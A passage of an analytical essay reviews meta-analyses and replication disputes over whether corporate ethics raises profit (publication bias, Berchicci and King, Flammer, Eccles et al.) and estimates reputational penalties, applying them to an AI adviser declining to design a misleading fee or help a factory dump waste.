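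Reviewers have no record of unpublished studies, so they have to look for signs of them in the published ones. Suppose the true correlation is .05. A study of 100 firms has a standard error of about .10, so chance typically moves its result by that much in either direction, and the result will be significant only if it is at least about .20. If journals publish only significant results, every positive result published from a study that small will be at least four times the true correlation. A study of 10,000 firms has a standard error of .01, so it can easily detect a correlation of .05 and be published without overstating it. Reviewers therefore suspect publication bias when small studies report larger effects than large studies do.

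Reviewers often check for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its standard error. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it, forming an upside-down funnel. If one side of the wide end is nearly empty, some studies may be missing.

A regression can put a number on the same pattern. The reviewer fits a straight line to the studies:

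reported effect = b + a × standard error.

The slope, a, measures how much more studies exaggerate the correlation as their standard errors grow. The constant, b, estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. For example, if studies with standard errors of .10, .05 and .02 report average correlations of .25, .15 and .09, they fit a line with a = 2 and b = .05. The simple average of the three correlations is .16, but the estimate for a perfectly precise study is only .05. Reviewers usually divide both sides of the equation by the standard error before fitting the line, so that precise studies have more influence.

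Rost and Ehrmann applied these tests to 2,263 results from 162 studies of ethics and profit. The funnel plot was lopsided, with many weak positive results while the corresponding weak negative ones were largely missing. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the studies from the two earlier reviews.

| Studies reanalyzed | Average correlation | After correcting for bias | Chance of being in the more profitable half, before and after |
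|---|---|---|---|
| Rost and Ehrmann's own collection | .075 to .090 | .033 to .037 | 52–53%, then 51% |
| Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh's | .133 | .037 to .051 | 54%, then 51–52% |
| Orlitzky and colleagues' | .235 | .124 | 58%, then 54% |

The correction removed about half or more of the association in each case. When Rost and Ehrmann used more elaborate versions of the regression on their own collection, the corrected effect ranged from −.006 to .029 and was significant in only two of six versions. They concluded that the link is mostly absent.

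Rost and Ehrmann also compared how often different kinds of studies found a significantly positive link between ethics and profit. Among studies published after 1995, 59% did, compared with 43% of earlier ones. The share was 72% in high-impact journals and 30% in low-impact ones. Studies with weaker methods, which made no adjustment for industry, lasting differences between firms or time lags, found such a link about twice as often as studies that did adjust for them. Journal articles reported more positive results than unpublished working papers, but most of that difference disappeared after accounting for other features of the studies. Rost and Ehrmann therefore suspect that the bias comes more from researchers not writing up disappointing results than from editors rejecting them.

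In *CSR and firm profitability*, Hirsch, Petersen and colleagues (2023) analyzed a larger sample of 7,800 results from 512 studies. They too found a small positive link, as well as publication bias in favor of significant results. The strength of the link depended on the statistical method and on whether a study adjusted for firm size. It was stronger in industrial sectors, and stronger in China than in the United States.

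A funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than publication bias. Small studies may measure ethics more carefully, or may look at industries where ethics matters more to profit. The regression can also overcorrect. If there is a real effect, large studies will almost always detect it, so selection hardly affects them and exaggerates only the results of smaller studies. The relationship between precision and reported effect is then curved, and a straight line fitted to it will be too low at the precise end. Rost and Ehrmann's figures may therefore somewhat understate the association.

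My best summary of these reviews would put the uncorrected correlation somewhere between .03 and .10,

 which means that a firm in the more ethical half has a 51 to 53% chance of being in the more profitable half. Allowing for the noise in modern ratings would raise the top of that range to about 54%. That supports the claim that ethical firms do at least as well as others, but an advantage this small would be hard for any one client to notice.

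### The file drawer

To check for publication bias, Orlitzky and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn their conclusions. Kurtz reports that it was as many as 1,000. Friede and colleagues made a similar calculation, got 717 and 987 for their two main averages, and ruled out publication bias. These numbers sound reassuring because it seems implausible that so many studies went unpublished.

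But the calculation assumes that the hidden studies find no effect on average. Suppose that ethics and profit are unrelated, that 1,000 teams test for a positive link, and that only the luckiest 5% publish. Those 50 studies will have results about 2.06 standard errors above zero on average, for a total of 103. The usual formula divides this total by 1.645, the threshold for significance in a one-sided test, then squares it and subtracts the number of published studies:

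(103 ÷ 1.645)² − 50 ≈ 3,900.

By the formula, it would therefore take nearly 3,900 hidden studies to make the combined result insignificant. Yet the 950 that are actually hidden cancel the published ones completely, because with the 50 most positive results removed, they average slightly below zero.

Rost and Ehrmann object that the count also does not show how large the effect would be without the bias. And it cannot detect results that researchers left out of papers they did publish.

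In *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2011), Orlitzky found signs that researchers' expectations affect the field's results. He divided the studies from the 2003 review by type of journal. The average corrected correlation was .49 in journals on business ethics and social issues, .41 in general management journals, and .22 in economics, finance and accounting journals. By the formula above, these correlations correspond to odds of about 66%, 63% and 57%.

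Wishful thinking isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. Finance journals may rely more on market measures, which Orlitzky and colleagues had found to be less closely related to ethics than accounting profit is. Economists tend to expect no link, yet their results were still positive on average, which is some of the better evidence that publication bias hasn't created the whole association.

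### Thousands of ways to analyze the same data

Researchers can also be selective within a single study. They choose which measure of profit to use, how to add up the ethics scores, what to adjust for and which outliers to drop. If they try several combinations and present only one that links ethics to profit, the reported association will look stronger than it is, even if every study is published.

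Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, examined six influential articles from the same journal that used the same data sources but reached different conclusions. One found that ethical firms were more profitable. Another found no link after adjusting for spending on research and development. A third found a link only for firms that spent little on research. Berchicci and King listed the choices of method in the six articles, combined them in every workable way, and ran all 3,200 analyses on data from 1991 to 2015.

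Of the analyses that measured performance by return on assets, 50% found a significantly positive link, 47% found no significant link and 3% found a significantly negative one. For market value, the shares were 47%, 41% and 12%. A researcher who picked an analysis at random would have had about an even chance of finding a significantly positive link, which is close to the share of positive results in Friede and colleagues' vote count.

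Most of the choices disputed in the six articles made little difference. The four ways of adding up the ethics scores ranked firms almost identically, and adjusting for research spending did not remove the link. The result depended on whether the analysis compared firms with each other or compared each firm with itself in other years. Comparisons between firms mostly showed a positive link. When Berchicci and King compared each firm only with itself, fewer than 1% of the estimates were positive, none of them significantly, and about 6% were significantly negative.

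Firms with high ethics scores tend to be more profitable than other firms, but a firm doesn't tend to be more profitable in the years when its own score is higher. This is some evidence against the idea that a firm gains by improving its conduct, but it isn't decisive, because ratings are very noisy and change slowly, and benefits may take years to arrive. Berchicci and King treat the pattern as a source of hypotheses for later studies to test.

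In another influential study, Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim compared companies that had adopted environmental and social policies by the early 1990s with similar companies that hadn't. They reported that the early adopters later had higher stock returns and better accounting results. King (2024) tried to replicate the study in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance* and concluded that its evidence was too weak to support those claims.

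### The dispute over material issues

Perhaps the average link is weak because it mixes conduct that affects profit with conduct that doesn't. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon tested this idea in *Corporate Sustainability* (2015), a working paper that *The Accounting Review* published in 2016. They used the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board's list of the issues most likely to affect companies' finances in each of 45 industries. The board (SASB) is a nonprofit that writes disclosure standards, and Serafeim had served on its Standards Council. These "material" issues mainly concerned governance and products for financial firms, and the environment for oil, gas and mining companies.

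Khan and colleagues matched the list to the 109 items in KLD's ratings and gave each company one score for material issues and another for the rest. They took the yearly change in each score and removed the part associated with changes in the company's size, valuation, profitability and debt. Then they calculated what an investor would have earned over the following year by holding the companies whose scores improved most.

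The companies that improved most on material issues beat a standard benchmark by about 3% to 8% a year, depending on the cutoff and on how much weight large companies received. Improvement on immaterial issues made no significant difference. Companies that did well on material issues and badly on immaterial ones did best, beating the benchmark by 6% a year. Companies that did well on both trailed them by about four percentage points, although each of these groups had only roughly 35 to 50 companies a year.

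Berchicci and King reanalyzed this finding in a 2022 article also titled *Corporate Sustainability*. They reproduced the original estimate, but after varying its assumptions, they concluded that it was a statistical artifact. They also used machine learning to test whether past sustainability data could forecast stock returns. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes the link they found as weaker and more complicated than the original study suggested.

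In *Material ESG Alpha*, Ahn, Patatoukas and Skiadopoulos attribute the high returns to the kind of companies that improve on material issues, which tend to be already large, profitable and slow-growing for their sector. Khan and colleagues had adjusted for companies' size and changes in profitability, but not for their existing level of profitability. Once Ahn and colleagues accounted for profitability and growth, the extra return disappeared. An investor could have matched both the returns and the ESG scores of the winning companies by picking stocks on ordinary financial data alone.

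Khan and colleagues presented their stock-return result as first evidence, and it held up when they used two simpler benchmarks and when they removed companies with ties to alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons. They also found that companies with better scores on material issues had faster sales growth and larger gains in profit margins over the next three years, which a fashion for ESG shares couldn't easily explain. Ahn and colleagues' explanation fits the stock returns better than it fits those later gains, and they say their evidence doesn't rule out that investments in sustainability create value. Still, the stock-return result is too fragile to count as good evidence that ethics pays.

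Even if Khan and colleagues are right, their finding supports only refusals that concern material issues, and the lender's misleading fee might be one. They found no reward for doing better on immaterial issues, which would include waste that nobody will trace back to the factory.

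## Whether ethics raises profit or profit pays for ethics

The small positive correlation between ethics and profit could arise in at least three ways. Ethics may raise profit, as when a lender that treats its borrowers fairly keeps them longer and spends less on lawyers. Or profit may pay for ethics, as when a lender that has had a good year can afford to drop an unpopular fee. It would then be a mistake to credit the good year to the lender's fairness. Researchers call this form of reverse causality the "slack resources" explanation, slack being money that a firm doesn't need for its ordinary operations. Finally, something else may raise both. Good managers may keep costs down and also treat people decently, and spending on research may give a manufacturer products that are both cleaner and more popular.

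The three explanations predict different results for a client that takes on a more ethical adviser. If ethics raises profit, the client gains. If spare money pays for ethics, the client bears the cost of each refusal with no return, so it will probably tolerate refusals in good years and look for a way around them in bad ones. If good management produces both ethics and profit, the adviser's refusals change the client's conduct but not its management, so profit doesn't rise. An AI adviser might improve the management too, but an equally able adviser without scruples would bring the same improvement. It is also unclear whether ethics raises profit or profit pays for ethics at AI companies that limit how customers use their models, since the successful ones can best afford limits.

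### Which comes first

A cause should come before its effect, so many researchers have looked at whether ethical conduct or profit comes first. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link*, compared the ethics scores of 469 large American companies in 1990 with their profits in the years before and after. They found a positive link between the scores and both earlier and later profits, and proposed a "virtuous circle" in which profit pays for good conduct, which then brings more profit.

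However, two positive links don't establish that ethics and profit each raise the other. As with the halo effect, past profit can link ethics to later profit even if ethics doesn't raise profit. A researcher can control for past profit by comparing firms that were equally profitable in 1989 and checking whether the more ethical ones earned more in 1991. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, but it only tests whether one thing helps to predict another. For example, a new chief executive might improve the treatment of staff in the first year and cut waste in the third, and ethics would then predict profit without causing it.

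Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber (2019), in *It is merely a matter of time*, collected 893 estimates from 142 studies of companies' environmental performance and sorted them by whether environmental or financial performance was measured first, and by how many years. The estimates are partial correlations, so each one already accounts for whatever else the original study adjusted for.

| Years between measurements | Environmental performance first, financial performance later | Financial performance first, environmental performance later |
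|---|---|---|
| 1 | .030 | .104 |
| 2 | .110 | −.058 (not significant) |
| 3 | .158 | .055 (not significant) |
| 5 | .117 | no estimate |

Taken at face value, the table supports the first two explanations, each on a different timescale. A profitable year is followed by better environmental performance the next year, but then the effect disappears, perhaps because firms spend a windfall on one-off projects. Better environmental performance is followed by little change in profit after one year, but by higher profit after two or more. Hang and colleagues connect this delay to the Porter hypothesis, named after the business scholar Michael Porter, which holds that pollution is often a sign of wasted materials, so pressure to pollute less can lead firms to more efficient processes. These processes take time to develop.

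The larger numbers in the table deserve less weight. The three-year figure is about twice the average of .072 across all the estimates, and Hang and colleagues call for more studies of long-term effects. The association also seems to be weakening. The average lagged correlation was .030 in studies whose data came mostly from after 2000, compared with .103 in studies with earlier data.

The type of environmental measure also matters. Hang and colleagues separated "reactive" measures, such as the air filters a plant installs to comply with the law, from the rest. The average lagged correlation was .021 (not significant) for reactive measures and .069 for everything else. If the adviser in the earlier factory example refuses to recommend dumping, the factory has to pay for proper disposal, which is a reactive measure, so the lower figure applies. To get the savings that Porter described, the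 factory would have to redesign its process to produce less waste, and the adviser's refusal alone doesn't bring that about.

Reverse causality can also make ethics look less profitable than it is. Hang and colleagues describe a "managerial opportunism" hypothesis, in which managers are paid according to short-term profit, so they cut environmental spending in good years to earn more and raise it in bad years to distract from poor results. Their one-year figure suggests that the effect of slack resources is usually stronger.

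### Spare money and research spending

Better evidence on whether money drives ethics comes from cases where firms got money for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) uses the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when some firms that had struggled to raise money could suddenly do so easily because their share prices soared. These firms' conduct improved more than that of firms that had never been short of money, and the improvement was temporary, as we would expect if spare money pays for ethics. Since better conduct didn't cause the rise in share prices, this is fairly good evidence that money leads to ethics, though it doesn't rule out that ethics also leads to money.

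The best-known argument for a third factor is McWilliams and Siegel's *Corporate social responsibility and financial performance* (2000). They observed that research spending raises profit and that ethical firms tend to do more research, partly because new products are one way of being responsible. A study that ignores research will therefore attribute some of the profit from research to ethics. In their data on 524 American firms from 1991 to 1996, ethics was positively linked to profit, but the link disappeared when they adjusted for research.

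A factor modestly correlated with both ethics and profit can produce a false link between them as large as the one researchers usually find. If research spending has a correlation of .30 with each, and nothing else connects them, ethics and profit will have a correlation of .09. But research spending may not explain the link, since in Berchicci and King's analyses the link remained after they adjusted for it and disappeared only when they compared each firm with itself over time.

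We would expect that pattern if the third factor is lasting, such as a firm's culture or the general quality of its management, because comparing a firm with itself cancels out everything about it that stays the same. It also counts a little against the slack resources explanation, since a firm that spends its windfalls on good conduct should look more ethical around the years when it is more profitable. But noise in the scores could hide real effects in either direction.

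*Strategic CSR* (Vishwanathan, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 344 studies, suggests that the link between corporate social responsibility and financial performance is small and mostly disappears under better methods. The average correlation was .07. It fell to .03 when only partial correlations, which control for other differences between firms, were used, and to .02 among those that also tried to correct for reverse causality and omitted factors. The remaining correlation is not zero, and the corrections are reliable only if their assumptions hold.

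### Votes that could have gone either way

The ideal test would assign ethical policies to firms at random. Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, approximated this by studying the annual meetings of American companies, where shareholders can propose and vote on social and environmental policies.

Companies whose shareholders overwhelmingly support such a proposal probably differ in many ways from companies whose shareholders reject it. But a company where a proposal gets 50.5% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.5%, because the few votes that decide the outcome have nothing to do with how profitable or well managed the company is. So if one group does better afterwards, the proposal is the likely cause. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a sudden jump in company performance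 at the 50% threshold.

Close votes also let researchers use the change in the share price on the day of the vote to measure what investors think the policy is worth. Investors can't predict the result, so the price doesn't fully reflect it before the meeting, as it would if everybody expected the proposal to pass.

Flammer found that shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 0.92% better on the day of the vote than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. These votes usually don't bind directors, so passing a proposal raises the chance that the company adopts it by only about 52 percentage points. Dividing 0.92% by that increase gives the effect of adopting the policy, which is 1.77% of the company's value. The companies that passed proposals also had faster sales growth and higher output per worker in the following years, so the investors' reaction seems to have been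 more than a fad. The gains were smaller at companies that already had good ethics scores.

This is the best evidence in this literature that an ethical policy can raise a firm's value, and neither slack resources nor good management explains it well. But the design measures the effect only for proposals that received close to 50% of the vote, and most social and environmental proposals in those years fell far short of that. Proposals that came close needed support from about half of the voting shares, most of which belong to investors who care about returns, so they were probably unusually good for business. They also tended to be modest, typically asking a company to publish a sustainability report or add sexual orientation to its anti-discrimination policy. American rules let companies keep most proposals about ordinary business operations off the ballot, so shareholders would rarely get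 to vote on whether a lender should give up a particular profitable fee.

Proposals that ask for more may have a different effect. Sustainability Online's *Shareholder activism can help 'clean up' corporate climate damage* (2026) describes research suggesting that shareholder pressure can reduce a company's environmental damage, but at a financial cost to investors. One would expect good conduct to cost the most here, because environmental damage falls largely on third parties.

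### A disputed comparison of matched firms

Far more people have relied on Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim's *The impact of corporate sustainability on organizational processes and performance* (2014), which linked early adoption of environmental and social policies to better stock returns and accounting results. Former US vice president Al Gore and a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission have cited it, and no article published in the journal *Management Science* since has had more citations.

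The study's method was meant to exclude the second and third explanations. Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim paired each of 90 early adopters, which they called "high sustainability" companies, with a "low sustainability" company that had adopted almost none of the policies. Each pair was in the same industry and similar in size, profitability, debt and a few other respects. If the pairs are alike, differences in later performance can't be due to differences in earlier profit. But matching does little to control for unmeasured traits, such as the quality of management, and if the pairs are only loosely alike, the comparison shows only a correlation between firms.

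The dispute is mostly about how alike the paired companies were. According to the article, 88 of the 90 pairs met a very strict standard of similarity. When King tried to replicate the study, he could match only 9 companies on average by that standard. He then simulated the matching under favorable conditions and got 12 to 20 matches. In 500 attempts, he never came close to 88.

King could not recreate the original sample exactly because Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim had used about 200 interviews to decide which companies qualified. He had 109 candidates for the 90 places, so he drew 90 at random 400 times and matched each draw using four standards, from strict to loose, which made 1,600 versions of the comparison. The high-sustainability companies had higher stock returns in about three-quarters of the versions, but the difference was never statistically significant. On accounting results,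 they did significantly better in ten comparisons and significantly worse in 109. King also reassigned the "high" and "low" labels at random within each pair, which removes any real effect, and got much the same results, though the real data showed a slight hint of higher stock returns for the high-sustainability companies.

The original article's own figures were also weaker than its conclusion. It made six comparisons of financial performance. In the comparison that gave larger companies more weight, the high-sustainability companies' stock returns were ahead by about 0.37 percentage points a month, or 4.4 a year, and the article correctly reported this as significant. When every company counted equally, the gap was about 0.18 points a month. The article called that significant at the 10% level, but King calculated that it could not have been. For the other four comparisons, all of accounting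 results, it reported no significance tests. If ethics made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

King writes in Trellis' *A landmark sustainability study was wrong. Correcting it took two years* that Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim did not answer his emails, and that *Management Science* rejected his comment on the article after reviewers objected to its tone. He then posted publicly about the result the article had wrongly called significant. Within days the journal published Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim's correction, *Erratum* (2025). They said they had meant to write "not significant" and had left out the "not".

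They later acknowledged that the article had misdescribed the matching too. They said the description came from an exploratory study they had cut to save space, and that a few sentences stayed in by mistake. King doubts this explanation and argues that the admission makes the results impossible to interpret. He complained to two of the universities involved. By his account, London Business School, where Ioannou works, found poor practice but no intentional falsehood, and Harvard Business School would not tell him whether it had taken any action. As of spring 2026, he said, nobody had corrected the description of the method in *Management Science*, though the journal was reviewing a new comment from him. The journal that published his replication ran two commentaries on the debate in its first issue of 2026, according to the Academy of Management (2026).

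"Impossible to interpret" may be a little strong. Companies that adopted these policies early may well have had somewhat higher returns, as they did in most of King's versions. But without close matches, the study can't separate the effect of the policies from the effect of already being a better company, and separating them was supposed to be its main advantage over earlier work. King's strictest comparisons involved very few companies, so his failure to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

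The study included only companies that existed and reported their accounts for the whole period from 1993 to 2010. This requirement alone removed 31% of the companies in King's reconstruction. Both groups did better than the market, probably in part because all the companies in them had survived. Because the study left out firms that failed or were taken over, it can't show whether ethics helps firms survive, which matters for market selection.

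### Four ways that ethics might pay

Vishwanathan and colleagues tested four ways that ethical conduct might raise profit. An ethical firm may gain a better reputation, which attracts customers and staff. Employees, investors and others who already deal with the firm may repay good treatment, for example by working harder or lending at lower interest rates. The researchers call this stakeholder reciprocation. The firm may face less risk. And it may become more innovative, because people share ideas with it or because cleaner production requires new methods.

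The researchers estimated the strength of each route by multiplying the link between ethics and the intermediate step by the link between that step and financial performance. For reputation, this was .10 times .05, or .005. Reciprocation came to .002, and lower risk and innovation to about .004 each. Together the four routes explain .015 of the total link of .075, or 20%, and the remaining .06 is a direct link.

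Vishwanathan and colleagues suggest that undiscovered routes may account for much of the remaining 80%, but that share could equally be the part of the correlation that isn't causal. Even the 20% is uncertain. The researchers measured innovation partly by research spending, which McWilliams and Siegel treated as an outside factor that makes ethics look profitable. Research spending counts as a benefit of ethics only if ethics leads firms to do more research, and the correlations would be the same if research-minded firms just happened to be more ethical. The adjustment for past profit is also doubtful, because past and current profit were negatively correlated in the few samples available, though they are normally positively correlated.

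The four routes also add little profit. Suppose a lender has $1 billion in assets, and return on assets has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among lenders. If the lender improves its whole ethical record by one standard deviation, the four routes together raise its return on assets by .015 × 5 = .075 percentage points, or $750,000 a year. The misleading fee in the earlier example would bring in $2 million a year, and giving it up would improve the lender's record by much less than one standard deviation.

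A refusal could in principle work through any of the four routes, but some are much more plausible than others. Reputation is the least plausible. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that it depends on conduct that a broad audience can see, and nobody sees a fee that a lender decided not to charge. A donation to charity is far more visible and may cost less. The lender could advertise that its adviser refuses to design hidden fees, but its competitors can advertise their honesty too. Reputation was also the only route that failed when the researchers used only studies that followed firms over time, though that may be because there were fewer such studies.

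People can reciprocate without publicity, but only if they know they have benefited. Borrowers who never see the fee have no reason to feel grateful, although over the years they may notice that this lender doesn't add unexpected charges. Employees are more likely to reciprocate, because the staff who would have had to sell the fee know that the lender dropped it. Cheaper borrowing is less certain. King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance?*, argues that the method of a well-known study can't support its conclusion that responsible firms have better access to finance. Vishwanathan and colleagues found hardly any studies of whether communities, such as the people downstream of the factory, repay good treatment.

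If an adviser refuses to help a factory dump waste, the factory may innovate by looking for a process that produces less waste, and it may find one that saves money. It may also just pay for disposal. An adviser that suggests a better process is more useful than one that only refuses, but it could make the same suggestion without refusing to help with dumping.

Lower risk is the most plausible route, because it works even if nobody learns of the refusal. A lender that never charges the fee can't be sued over it. The average of .004 may understate this benefit, because the researchers measured risk mainly by how much a firm's returns vary, which doesn't capture the rare disasters a firm avoided. As an example of a disaster that did happen, they cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which they attribute partly to a culture in which employees were afraid to question targets or give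 their superiors bad news. Managers in a company like that might well ignore an adviser's warning, but they would find a refusal harder to ignore. However, managers who don't want to hear bad news from their staff are also unlikely to choose an adviser that refuses.

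## What misconduct costs a firm, and why it matters who is harmed

If a refusal pays mainly by keeping the client out of trouble, its value depends on how much trouble the particular strategy would cause. Average profits can't settle that. Economists instead compare what a firm gains from a harmful act with what it can expect to lose. Gary Becker applied this approach to crime in 1968, and Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use it to examine a chemical company's decision to pollute. By the same reasoning, an adviser's refusal pays the client when

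p × (F + R) > G.

G is the profit from going ahead, and p is the chance that the harm comes to light. F is the legal cost if it does, including fines, damages and cleanup. R is the reputational penalty, the value the firm loses after exposure beyond those legal costs.

Suppose a plan would earn $10 million but has a one-in-five chance of costing $40 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost is $8 million, so a client who cares only about money should go ahead. This calculation treats a one-in-five chance of losing $40 million as no worse than a certain loss of $8 million. That is reasonable for shareholders who own many companies, but less so for the owner of a single firm that a scandal could ruin.

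### How researchers estimate lost reputation

Fines and settlements are often public, so F is fairly easy to find. Nobody sends a firm a bill for its lost reputation, so researchers estimate R from share prices, using a method called an event study. They compare the firm's return on the day the news breaks with the return they would expect given how the whole market moved:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return).

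The constants a and b, estimated from the share's returns over roughly the previous year, describe how it usually moves with the market. Suppose a lender is worth $1 billion and its shares normally rise and fall one for one with the market (a = 0, b = 1). News of a misleading fee breaks, and the shares fall 5% on a day when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is −6%, a loss of $60 million. If investors expect the lender to pay $8 million in fines and refunds, the other $52 million is the estimate of R.

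R is therefore whatever is left over. It includes lost customers and more expensive credit, but also the time managers spend on the investigation and anything else investors learned that day. Some of this isn't a cost of misconduct. If a regulator bans the fee, for instance, the share price will fall because investors expect less fee income, but a lender that had refused to charge the fee would never have had that income. Good event studies try to remove such effects.

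### Investors, customers and everybody else

The best-known estimate of R concerns false accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that American federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Firms lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. Part of that loss only corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. The researchers used the assets that firms later wrote off to estimate this part at 24.5% of the total dollar loss. Legal penalties accounted for 8.8% and lost reputation for 66.6%, about 7.5 times as much. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

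The figure of 7.5 is a ratio of totals, and a few very large cases dominate those totals. The average firm lost $397 million, but the median firm lost only $21 million, and most firms paid no fine or settlement. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much any given firm will lose relative to its fine.

The results for pollution are very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, share prices fell by 0.62% on average, and about a fifth of the loss was due to reputation, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies facing larger fines lost more value, but the type of harm made no difference. *Reputational penalties for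 environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either, although average legal penalties had risen.

The usual explanation is that a firm's trading partners react to misconduct that might harm them. Investors lied to by a firm will want a higher return before they trust it again, while a paint buyer has no reason to expect worse paint because the factory polluted a river. But false accounts and pollution differ in many other ways, and the two studies cover different kinds of firms.

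*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides a closer comparison, because its cases all involve the same kind of enforcement. Armour, Mayer and Polo studied penalties that British financial regulators imposed on listed companies between 2001 and 2011. The regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the fine, and shareholders rarely sued afterwards. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day, whereas in American cases the news can come out over several years. The study excluded every case where the news had leaked or coincided with other news, which left 40.

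| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine, as a share of market value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation, as a share of market value | 0.18% | none |

Firms that harmed customers or investors suffered a reputational penalty of about 2.3% of market value, measured as the fall in the share price minus the fine and compensation. That is roughly 7.5 times what they had to pay, about the same ratio as for false accounts. Ten of these 26 cases involved selling people unsuitable financial products, which is fairly close to the lender's misleading fee. There was no sign of a reputational penalty for firms that harmed third parties.

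Fourteen cases is a small number, and half of them were failures to report transactions properly, which few people would find shocking. Investors may have reacted little for that reason, and might react more strongly to a firm that poisoned a water supply. But regulators imposed larger fines for these offenses relative to the firms' value, so they apparently didn't consider them trivial. The pattern also remained when Armour and colleagues included cases they had first excluded, though the estimates became less precise. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they argue that penalties for harming third parties should be much larger, because the market doesn't impose a penalty of its own.

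Bribery also harms mostly third parties. A firm that bribes an official to win a contract harms rival bidders and taxpayers, while the official gains. Shapira and Zingales cite earlier studies finding that bribery, like pollution, brings no significant reputational penalty, and suggest that shareholders may not object as long as profits rise. Without a reputational penalty, a bribe is profitable whenever the gain exceeds the expected legal cost. If a bribe brings in $10 million after expenses and has a 30% chance of being discovered, the legal cost upon discovery would have to exceed about $33 million to make it unprofitable.

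However, a firm that pays a bribe usually has to hide it in its accounts, which deceives investors. All 585 firms in the study of false accounts allegedly broke accounting rules from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, and regulators first noticed some of them because of bribery. So a bribe can also expose a firm to the much larger penalty for lying to its investors.

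### How often firms get caught

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients, about a fifth of large American listed companies, then had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check everything carefully. Journalists and investors betting on falling share prices were also looking for similar frauds.

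Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, assume that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports. They also assume that the extra scrutiny exposed all of these clients' existing frauds. The normal chance of detection is then the rate at which frauds surfaced at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if frauds came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, the normal chance would be one in three.

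Dyck and colleagues estimate that one in three frauds comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing one. These are alleged frauds, since companies nearly always settle before a verdict. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, frauds surfaced at similar rates among Andersen's former clients and other companies. This suggests that Andersen's clients weren't unusually dishonest, and that the extra scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

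The true chance of detection is probably lower than one in three, because even suspicious new auditors must have missed some frauds. Dyck and colleagues cite one study that estimates it at only 6%, by inferring hidden manipulation from a model of chief executives' incentives. Auditors also check the accounts of large listed companies, but nobody audits a lender's fees for clarity in the same way or tests every stream for every chemical, so p could be even lower for the lender and the factory.

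### The two examples in numbers

Suppose that the lender's fee and the factory's dumping would each bring in $10 million, that each has a 30% chance of coming to light, and that the legal cost would be $5 million in either case. The lender's victims are its customers, so its reputational penalty might be 7.5 times the legal cost, or $37.5 million. The factory's victims are third parties, so its reputational penalty is zero. The expected costs are

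lender: 0.3 × (5 + 37.5) = $12.75 million,

factory: 0.3 × (5 + 0) = $1.5 million.

Refusing makes the lender $2.75 million better off and the factory $8.5 million worse off, though the gain, the legal cost and the chance of exposure are the same for both. The difference comes entirely from whether the victims do business with the firm.

The next table varies the chance of exposure and the legal cost. It keeps the lender's reputational penalty at $37.5 million because Armour and colleagues found that reputational losses were unrelated to the size of the fine.

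| Chance of exposure | Legal cost | Lender's expected cost | Factory's expected cost | Who gains from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5 million | $12.75 million | $1.5 million | Lender only |
| 10% | $5 million | $4.25 million | $0.5 million | Neither |
| 90% | $5 million | $38.25 million | $4.5 million | Lender only |
| 30% | $40 million | $23.25 million | $12 million | Both |
| 60% | $20 million | $34.5 million | $12 million | Both |

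The lender's decision depends mostly on the chance of exposure. Refusing pays if that chance is above about 24%, the bottom of Dyck and colleagues' confidence interval. If the chance is 6%, refusing costs the lender more than $7 million. Better detection alone doesn't change the factory's decision, because even certain exposure would cost it only $5 million. To change it, the law has to make the factory pay more than it gained, and considerably more if exposure is uncertain.

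Larger fines can also backfire. Shapira and Zingales point out that the more a company stands to lose from exposure, the more it will spend on concealment, so raising F may lower p. They therefore prefer measures that reveal information, such as paying employees who report pollution a share of the resulting penalty.

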